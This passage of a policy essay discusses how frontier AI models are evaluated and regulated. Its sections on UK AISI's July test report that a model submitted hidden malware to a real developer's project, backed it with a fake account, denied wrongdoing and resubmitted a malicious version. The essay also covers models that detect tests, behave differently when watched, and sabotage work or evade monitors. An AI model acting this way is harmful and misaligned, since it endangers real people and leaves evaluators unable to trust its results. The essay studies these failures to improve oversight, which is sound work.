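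OpenAI released both models anyway, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Its thresholds determine how much protection a model needs, but whether the company can release the model depends on someone's judgement that the protection is good enough.

Fixed thresholds are easier to check than a forecast of costs and benefits. Two evaluators who give the same model the same tasks should get similar scores. But a threshold can be in the wrong place, or the tests can become so easy that they no longer show whether a model has crossed it, as Anthropic found with biological knowledge. And if developers set their own thresholds, as the EU's Code and the FRONTIER Act allow, one company may be alarmed by a result that another considers routine.

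A better pass mark would combine the two approaches. Regulators could set common capability thresholds that trigger deeper testing and minimum safeguards, then ask an evaluator whether the remaining risk was acceptable. They could also cap that risk regardless of the benefits, and require any further safeguard whose cost was small compared with the harm it would prevent. Safety rules for nuclear power often work roughly this way. AI evaluators can't estimate the chance of an accident nearly as well as nuclear engineers can, so a cap would at first depend heavily on expert judgement, but the experts would at least have to state how much risk they were accepting.

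### What METR added at Anthropic

Three reviews by METR show what an outsider can add to a company's reports. Each concerned the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that people cannot make the results safe in time.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of its staff. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at answering such questions about their own productivity. The reasoning also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

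Anthropic published its next risk report in August. In the public version, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was slightly below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

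The public statement was defensible, but it omitted how close the judgment was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, though it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR published that review on 5 November alongside a much larger study of its own. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR data on unreleased models, training and computing, and METR interviewed about 15 key employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

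The main measurement used an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been rising on that scale 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes as much progress in a year as it previously made in about 23 months. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI, again with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

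Anthropic had already published a lower estimate, 1.7, with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the public had not seen. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. If so, even specialists had misjudged the pace of research until they saw the company's internal data.

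But readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. That right is worth writing into law, because otherwise readers could mistake a redacted report for a complete one.

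Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from the government. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could ask for an IVO's unredacted assessment.

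Five days after METR's study, Anthropic announced that it had met its own research threshold. METR does not deserve all the credit for the announcement, since Anthropic had invited it in and was preparing its own analysis. Outside researchers have also found gaps in how developers monitor their own AI agents.

### UK AISI's July test

UK AISI found its best-known result of 2026 by accident. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models through 122 attempts on two cyber ranges to measure how well they could hack, with the classifiers switched off for at least Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI found 19 actions in ten of the runs that went beyond what the test allowed, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

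In the worst case, Mythos 5 mistook two software developers for part of the exercise. It submitted a code change with hidden malware to a real project, then used a second fake account to vouch for it. When another user identified the code as malicious, Mythos 5 denied wrongdoing and replaced it with another malicious version, claiming to have fixed a mistake. The developer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no real-world harm. Its staff stopped the tests within about an hour of a security alert.

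UK AISI then investigated why this had happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the moment just before the model submitted its malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, and separately asked it about the plan.

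After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. With an added section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

This matters when specifying an evaluation because asking a model what it thinks of an action takes far fewer resources than watching it work on a long task. An evaluator who only questioned Mythos 5 would have missed how badly it behaved while working. Other models had the same problem to some extent. Six of the seven in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would cause harm. However, the result depended partly on the wording. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between what a model said and what it did in just three models, all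 from Anthropic.

The experiment has other limits. It put the rules in Mythos 5's summary of its past work, and the model may have given them less weight there than in its instructions, where evaluators usually put them. It also ran the model without classifiers, though customers normally get these models with them. Because the setting was unusual, the results don't show how often Mythos 5 would attack strangers in ordinary use.

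Evaluators can cause the harm they are looking for. A contract or law that lets outsiders test a model without its safeguards should also require a secure environment, live monitoring and a quick way to stop the test. UK AISI has strengthened all of its own protections.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could pass an alignment evaluation and then misbehave in deployment. It could also deliberately underperform on a capability test.

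In 96% of cases in one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the July attack because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the attack, but this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment, and an observer can't tell from the result alone whether that was a reason.

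Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower. In 43% of its automated audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence an important choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. This doesn't conflict with the higher figure, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. A LessWrong user, cheema (2026), complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is reasonable, since readers need the size of the effect to know how far to discount a good score.

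Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls somewhat surprising. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they exaggerated how often the models misbehaved.

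Mythos 5 made a more dangerous mistake in July, when it treated real people as part of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model describes its situation as a simulation, because a model that attacks people it takes to be imaginary may also attack real people by mistake.

Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but OpenAI warns that a setting that one generation of models fails to recognise as artificial may be obvious to the next. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators who test for deception need to see inside the model. This white-box access could reveal signs that a model has identified a possible test, even if its output never mentions it. Evaluators could also study records of real use, which contain no test to recognise, although rare failures might not appear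 for months.

A law could require evaluators to report, with each alignment result, roughly how often the model identified its situation as a possible test, how they measured this, and how the model's behaviour differed when it did. This would disclose the problem but not solve it.

### Missing measures and late tests

Evaluators have no agreed measure of loss of control. They can count how often a model attacks a stranger, sabotages a project or evades a monitor, but each result depends on the situations they choose. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but cautioned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios. Nobody knows how to combine such results into one number or what number would be too high.

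Measuring AI's contribution to research is almost as hard. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence and estimated that the figure for the whole company was closer to two. An employee may write code 12 times as fast but still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

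METR's index has problems too. It measures tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving unusually fast. The result also depends on the starting period, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A law that required extra safeguards once AI had "doubled the pace of research" would have to specify which measure and period to use, because developers would otherwise choose the ones that suited them.

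Most of the evaluations in force or under discussion would also come late. The American review starts when a developer is nearly ready to share a model with outsiders, and under the EU's Code, developers are expected to report around the time of release. By then, the developer's own staff may have used the model for months. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026, and Anthropic was already using models like these to speed up its research.

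The FRONTIER Act would extend an IVO's work to internal use but require the IVO to report only once every six months. All three of those models could have finished training between two reports. The IVO could report more often, and the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment after a major change, but officials would first need to know about the change.

Congress could instead require a short evaluation before a developer gives a new model to most of its staff, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and a longer one while staff use it. An outside evaluator would need to be on site or have permanent access to keep up. The law would also have to say which of the many versions saved during training count as new models.

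## Choosing the evaluator and keeping it independent

An outside evaluator needs enough access and skill to find a problem, and enough independence to report it. A developer can hire an ordinary auditor or a government-licensed private assessor. The government can also do the evaluation itself, through a civilian agency such as CAISI or a security agency such as the NSA.

All four options have supporters in Washington. The White House Accord relies on auditors that companies hire. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would add licensed assessors, or IVOs. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the idea, argues that competing assessors can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give that job to the NSA.

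| | Hired auditor | Licensed assessor (IVO) | CAISI | NSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Depends on the contract, unless a law sets a minimum | Legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems | Depends on voluntary agreements | Legal right to models and to information about training and tests |
| Expertise | Varies widely | Must satisfy the licensing official | Broad, but few staff | Strongest on cyberattacks |
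| Clearances | Uncommon | Uncommon, and the bill requires none | Some classified testing | Routine |
| Speed | Can start once the parties agree terms | Could take over 18 months to begin | Already working, but short of staff | 30 days a model, with one possible extension |
| Main conflict of interest | The client pays and can switch auditors | The same, but a bad assessor can lose its licence | Political pressure | Its own uses for AI and for software flaws |
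| Supporters | White House, Accord signatories, Illinois | Trahan, Obernolte, Fathom | OpenAI | Gottheimer, Lawler |

### Auditors that companies hire

A developer can choose an auditor with the right skills and replace one that does poor work, but it can also replace a competent auditor for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. An auditor that fears losing a client has a reason to soften its report, even if nobody asks it to.

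The FRONTIER Act includes rules meant to limit this problem in the yearly compliance audit it would require of large developers. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor could see unredacted records and question staff, though the developer could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. But these rules would not stop a developer from hiring a more agreeable auditor the following year.

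An evaluator that depends on a company for access may still criticise it, as METR did with two of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. But METR is a nonprofit with a reputation for frankness, and a commercial auditor might treat its largest client more gently. Even METR has no right to further access. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the large AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them altogether.

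### How an IVO would get and lose its licence

An IVO would apply to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its application would set out its tests, how it would keep them up to date, who would carry them out, and how it would check that a developer had fixed any weaknesses. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that every part of this plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. An IVO could use subcontractors, but they would have to follow the same rules, and the IVO would remain responsible for their work.

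It may be hard to decide who counts as independent of the industry. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote audits of frontier AI. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, but they may also own shares in the companies an auditor would examine. If a group with similar funding applied for a licence, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether the donations disqualified it. A strict rule could exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models.

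The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- a change compromised its independence from the AI industry;
- new technology made its methods obsolete;
- it failed to meet its duties under the Act;
- a model it had verified did not meet the bill's standard for controlling catastrophic risk.

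An IVO could keep its licence in the last case by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report every weakness it finds. It might also report dozens of trivial ones to protect itself, which would make the serious ones easier to overlook.

Officials also have to be willing to revoke licences. If only two IVOs were operating and one lost its licence, every very large developer would have to use the other. Large companies have had a similar problem with financial auditors since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and left four big accounting firms. The bill would at least require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

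The threat of losing a licence matters more because victims could rarely sue. An IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. Some protection is sensible, since one lawsuit could bankrupt a small assessor. But this immunity covers even gross carelessness, so the Under Secretary would be almost the only person who could punish a bad IVO.

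The Under Secretary would be a political appointee, chosen by the Commerce Secretary under the version of the bill that Trahan and Obernolte introduced. An administration could therefore protect a lenient IVO or threaten a tough one. An earlier draft had CAISI issue the licences, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

The biggest gap is that the developer would still choose its IVO. Commerce could write stricter conflict-of-interest rules, but the bill does not require it to assign assessors or limit how long a developer can keep the same one.

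### CAISI and political pressure

CAISI does not depend on developers for its income, so it has less reason to please them. Its agreements with developers also cover some models with reduced safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can also draw on other agencies' expertise. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health among those that help it study national security risks.

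The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes a good case for using government evaluators. Certified private assessors are useful when there is too much work for the government to do, as in reviews of the many cloud services that federal agencies buy. The institute argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government reviewers might be faster to set up and easier to keep independent.

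Government reviewers still have to be independent of politicians, and events in 2026 raised doubts about CAISI's independence. It got a new director in April who was gone within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That month, the White House was planning to move three of the center's senior officials, who would report to two presidential advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people told AP that the move might bring the center more money and influence, but critics feared that the White House would weaken or suppress its findings.

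The centre had reportedly already been ordered to stop publishing its test results. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the administration to let it publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that its work helped American researchers and warned businesses about insecure Chinese models. The halt seems to have been incomplete, since the centre's NIST page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the first reports of the order. But AP found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. A government evaluator that publishes only unflattering reports about foreign models would not help Americans judge the models they use most.

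Congress could make this harder by giving the director a fixed term and requiring public summaries and full reports to congressional committees. But these protections may be weaker than they once were. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. It therefore proposes that the government oversee private auditors rather than rely only on its own experts.

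Recruitment creates a different conflict of interest. Few people outside the leading companies know how to test frontier models, so CAISI has to hire from the companies it examines, and many of its staff may hope to return. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods, but long cooling-off periods would make recruiting even harder for CAISI, which already pays less than the industry.

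### The NSA as evaluator

The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA their covered models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The reviews would assess whether the models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk. The NSA is a natural choice for the cyber tests because its staff know what hostile states can do and already hold clearances. It would probably need other agencies' help with biology.

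The NSA also has its own interests. It breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so it sometimes benefits from keeping a software flaw secret. If a model under review found a valuable new flaw, the NSA might want to use it before the software's maker could fix it. The agency is also part of the Defense Department, which was still fighting Anthropic in court in late 2026. Anthropic would have good reason to doubt that an NSA review of its next model was impartial, even if the reviewers did nothing wrong.

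Secrecy would make such doubts hard to settle. Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA's director decides when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers. A developer might learn that its model had failed without learning why, and the public might not learn of the failure at all. Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, which would keep civilian scientists involved. The NSA could run the classified tests while CAISI did everything else and published what it safely could.

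### Preventing evaluator shopping

Developers who choose their own evaluators may look for the least demanding one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in the most serious cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund.

Suppose there are three qualified evaluators and one is much more lenient than the others. A developer that can choose will pick the lenient one every time. With random assignment, its chance of getting that evaluator is one in three. The rating system could reduce that chance further by excluding the lenient evaluator.

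Anthropic would rate evaluators partly on the rigour of their published reasoning, which readers can judge. But a well-argued report can be based on a shallow test, particularly if redactions hide the details. An agency could learn more by having a second team repeat some of the tests.

Random assignment also has drawbacks. A group that specialises in biology should not have to test hacking skills, so the draw would have to be limited to evaluators qualified for the job. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works. Assigning an evaluator for two or three years before drawing again would preserve some of that knowledge without letting the relationship become too comfortable.

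Pooled funding removes a developer's power to punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund that would both choose and pay assessors. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a federal clearinghouse that would also accredit them. The clearinghouse's industry fee would be voluntary, and a developer with something to hide would be the least likely to join, a weakness that a compulsory fee would fix.

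Anthropic presents ratings, random assignment and pooled funding as possible additions to its basic requirement, which would let a developer choose its own evaluator as long as the evaluator had no financial interest in the company. Evaluators would be free to publish anything that was not confidential, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. This would discourage companies from pressuring evaluators in private.

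### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes the best test of rules like these, which took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, much as AI developers would under most current proposals.

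Working with the state's pollution regulator, the economists randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent technicians later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the economists also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

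Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common kind of air pollution. The true share, based on the repeat measurements, was 59%. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the legal limit, so honest error is unlikely to explain them.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report an illegal reading as legal. Auditing firms that worked under both systems also reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

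The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of the other plants, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The regulator was more likely to punish serious violations, so these polluters had more to fear from accurate audits.

The trial is strong evidence that letting people choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt an audit system, and that changing the incentives can repair it. The economists introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the trial can't show which change had the largest effect. A legislature that copied only the cheapest one might not get the same results.

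The rules are harder to apply to AI evaluation than to pollution measurement. A technician can measure smoke from a chimney again and compare it with a legal limit, but evaluators have no agreed measure of some AI risks, such as loss of control. Repeat checks would work best for capability tests, where a second team could give the same version of a model the same tasks. Random assignment would also have a smaller pool, because Gujarat had hundreds of plants, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and few qualified evaluators.

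AI evaluators may also be more honest to begin with. Nobody has found anything like Gujarat's false readings in METR's work. But today's evaluators are mostly specialists who chose this work because they worry about AI. If the law created a large market for audits, it would attract firms with more ordinary motives, and their clients would be some of the richest companies in the world.

### What Boeing's inspectors knew

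Supporters of strict AI rules often point to aviation, and the Institute for Security and Technology describes Anthropic's proposal as similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) regime. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, but it has never had enough staff to check every part of every design, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

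The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) found that Boeing had known of a danger years earlier. The company assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected MCAS activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

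Late in the design, Boeing also made MCAS more powerful and extended it to operate at low speeds. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed did not learn of that change until after the first crash. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

The FAA could have blocked the 737 MAX at any point, but it didn't because it lacked crucial information, and the people best placed to supply that information worked for Boeing. An AI agency would be in the same position if it relied on developers' own test results, even if it received them through an independent verification organization (IVO).

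However, delegation does not always fail. The FAA used it for decades while flying became much safer, and unlike Boeing's inspectors, who were Boeing employees, an IVO's staff would not be employed by the developer. Relying on government experts can also fail, since the committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. A regulator that copied the FAA should require developers to report significant changes to a model promptly, let evaluators run some tests themselves, and record whenever managers overrule them.

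### The capacity sum

If five developers each release six covered models a year and each review takes 30 days, the evaluator would have 30 reviews and 900 review-days of work a year. It would need at least three teams working all year. The June draft bill's $100 million a year for CAISI would allow about $3.3 million per review.

Six releases a year is probably too low an estimate for the busiest companies. From April to November 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. That is six releases in eight months, or nine a year, if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as one because they share an underlying model. OpenAI introduced at least five over roughly the same period. Some of these models might be too small for a law to cover, and other developers may release fewer. But at eight releases a year each, five developers would need 40 reviews,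 which would take 1,200 review-days and at least four teams, with $2.5 million for each review.

Even four teams would often fall behind, because releases come at irregular intervals. If they arrived at random, more than four models would need reviewing at once about 24% of the time. With six teams, the evaluator would be short of staff only about 5% of the time. But developers often time their releases to compete with one another, which would make the busy periods worse.

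CAISI's budget is far below $100 million. AP puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The think tank IFP puts it at $15 million by including a temporary loan from a federal technology fund, and estimates that CAISI would need $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. NIST requests $27 million in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, though *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the figure as $28 million.

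| Annual budget | Amount for each of 30 reviews | Amount for each of 40 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million, current allocation (AP) | $333,000 | $250,000 |
| $27 million, 2027 request (NIST) | $900,000 | $675,000 |
| $84 million, fully equipped centre (IFP) | $2.8 million | $2.1 million |
| $100 million, June draft bill | $3.3 million | $2.5 million |

These amounts are still too high, because CAISI also has to pay for designing tests, studying Chinese models and helping write standards. IFP's $84 million plan includes only $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring AI progress, not counting support staff and computing. That would be at most $457,000 for each of 30 reviews, which is enough for a limited (AAL-1) audit but not for a more thorough one. If CAISI divided $100 million in the same proportions, it would have about $544,000 for each review.

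Hiring staff may be harder than finding money. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for 28 at most and leave nothing for computing. NIST has requested 34 new posts but expects the equivalent of only 25 full-time staff in the first year. Two of the posts are for senior specialists in cyber offence, and most of the technical jobs would pay about $144,000 or $169,000.

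The requested money would also pay for far fewer reports than reviewing every release would require. NIST expects CAISI to publish four evaluations in 2027 without the extra money and eight with it, rising to 12 a year by 2029. CAISI could do more tests in private, but three or four permanent review teams would still be a large expansion.

Congress could easily fund evaluations by charging developers. Anthropic alone takes in more than $100 million a day. The FRONTIER Act would already charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend that fee to cover evaluations. The government should collect the fee and decide which evaluators receive it, so that no developer can reward or punish an evaluator.

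Because so few people are qualified, dividing the work would make sense. Government teams could test the most capable models before release, with the NSA handling the parts that need classified knowledge. Licensed assessors could do the longer audits of each company's safeguards and internal use of models, with an agency choosing the assessor. CAISI could also repeat a sample of the assessors' tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat.

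## Deciding what follows a bad result

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon and that its safeguards are easy to defeat. Under current American law, the developer normally decides whether to release the model anyway. When officials wanted a model off the market in June 2026, they had to use export controls. Proposals for a legal power designed for such cases range from publishing the evaluator's advice to shutting the model down.

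### Advice and reviews with a deadline

Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, the developer would decide how to respond to a bad result. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release but could only recommend changes. The developer would publish CAISI's findings with its own response, and could release the model regardless of the findings.

The Institute for Security and Technology describes this as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". Publication would still put some pressure on developers. If a developer ignored a warning and the predicted harm followed, victims would have strong evidence of carelessness in a lawsuit. Customers might also leave before anything went wrong. But as the institute points out, neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

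OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This would give developers a commercial reason to have their systems evaluated, but the rule would still allow agencies to use a model whose results were alarming, because it would have been evaluated.

The American AI Security Act would generally require developers to follow the evaluator's advice, according to MeriTalk. For example, if the NSA recommended a stronger filter on questions about pathogens, the developer would have to add it before release, unless the government missed its deadline.

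A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban developers from deploying an advanced model unless they complied with an Energy Department testing programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and that the ban would also cover open-source releases. The ban would depend on whether the developer complied with the programme, not on how the model performed in testing.

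### How much a fine would hurt

A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day. The table compares this daily revenue with the daily fines in the U.S. Senate bill, the FRONTIER Act and the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown.

| Bill and violation | Fine per day | Share of the company's daily revenue |
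| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act: no current registration | $10,000 | 0.01% |
| FRONTIER Act: breaking the reporting or assessment rules | Up to $1 million | 1.2% |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act: not complying with the testing programme | At least $1 million | At least 1.2% |
| AI Kill Switch Act: general violations | Up to $2 million | 2.4% |
| FRONTIER Act: defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million | 12% |
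| AI Kill Switch Act: violating the rules on shutdown orders | Up to $20 million | 24% |

Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a company makes a profit of $15 million a day from a model that officials have told it to withdraw. If it refused, it would still make $5 million a day after paying a daily fine of $10 million, but would lose $5 million a day if the fine were $20 million.

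The chance of getting caught matters too. Everyone would notice if a company kept selling a banned chatbot, but a company that secretly skipped an internal test might expect to get away with it half the time. A fine of $1 million a day would then have an expected cost of $500,000 a day.

A lead over competitors can be worth far more than a few weeks' profit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay to the company's next model "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Ignoring a rule for six weeks would cost at most $42 million if the penalty were $1 million a day, and $840 million if it were $20 million a day. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion after its first day of trading, so even the larger sum is about 0.04% of its value.

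Fixed fines are also hardest on small companies. The Kill Switch Act would cover a company earning $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. A fine of $20 million a day would soon ruin it. If the $30 billion company tripled its revenue, the same fine would fall from 24% to 8% of its daily revenue. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, which would avoid both problems. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide revenue would cost the $30 billion company $900 million, equal to 90 days of the FRONTIER Act's highest fine.

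Executives may worry more about prison than fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order, or told someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison. A court could also order the company to comply. If a legislature wants companies to obey orders rather than pay to ignore them, it needs measures like these as well as fines.

### Blocking a model through a court or an agency

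When Amodei called for a power to block dangerous models in June 2026, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported, Anthropic's accompanying framework set out four situations in which an agency could act:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
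- the developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until the developer had corrected the problem. It could restrict a model already in use only "in extreme cases". A developer might therefore have to hold back a safer new model while continuing to sell the risky old one.

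Anthropic offers lawmakers a choice between letting the agency impose these remedies itself and requiring it to sue for them. If the agency had to sue, a judge would hear both sides before a company lost its product, which is a strong protection against a hostile official. But the case might take too long to prevent the harm. Anthropic therefore suggests fast-tracked lawsuits or temporary orders that would expire unless a court upheld them.

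Another limit it suggests would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Suppose CAISI found that a model could help make a pathogen, but the developer and its evaluator disagreed. The agency could take the model off sale only by showing that the evaluator lacked competence, independence, time or access. A legislature that adopted this limit should at least let the agency order a second evaluation and act on the result.

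The FRONTIER Act would require fairly little after an ordinary bad result. A very large developer would have 14 days to tell its IVO how it planned to respond to a critical report, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The developer would send the IVO's opinion to the Commerce Department and publish a redacted version of the original report.

But the bill itself does not require a developer to follow the IVO's recommendations, and it sets no fine for a model that fails the safety standard. The department could fill this gap, because the bill instructs it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Without strong rules, a developer could publish a failing report and continue as before, as long as the danger did not justify an emergency order.

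### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could apply to the model's development, its release or the company's own use of it. A narrow order could, for example, cut off one group of users or allow access only with a particular safeguard switched on.

The company would normally have a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary served a provisional order, unless the danger was too urgent. If the Secretary served the order on 1 March, the company would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. A final order issued that day would last until 14 July, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly, without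 limit, by making a new finding each time.

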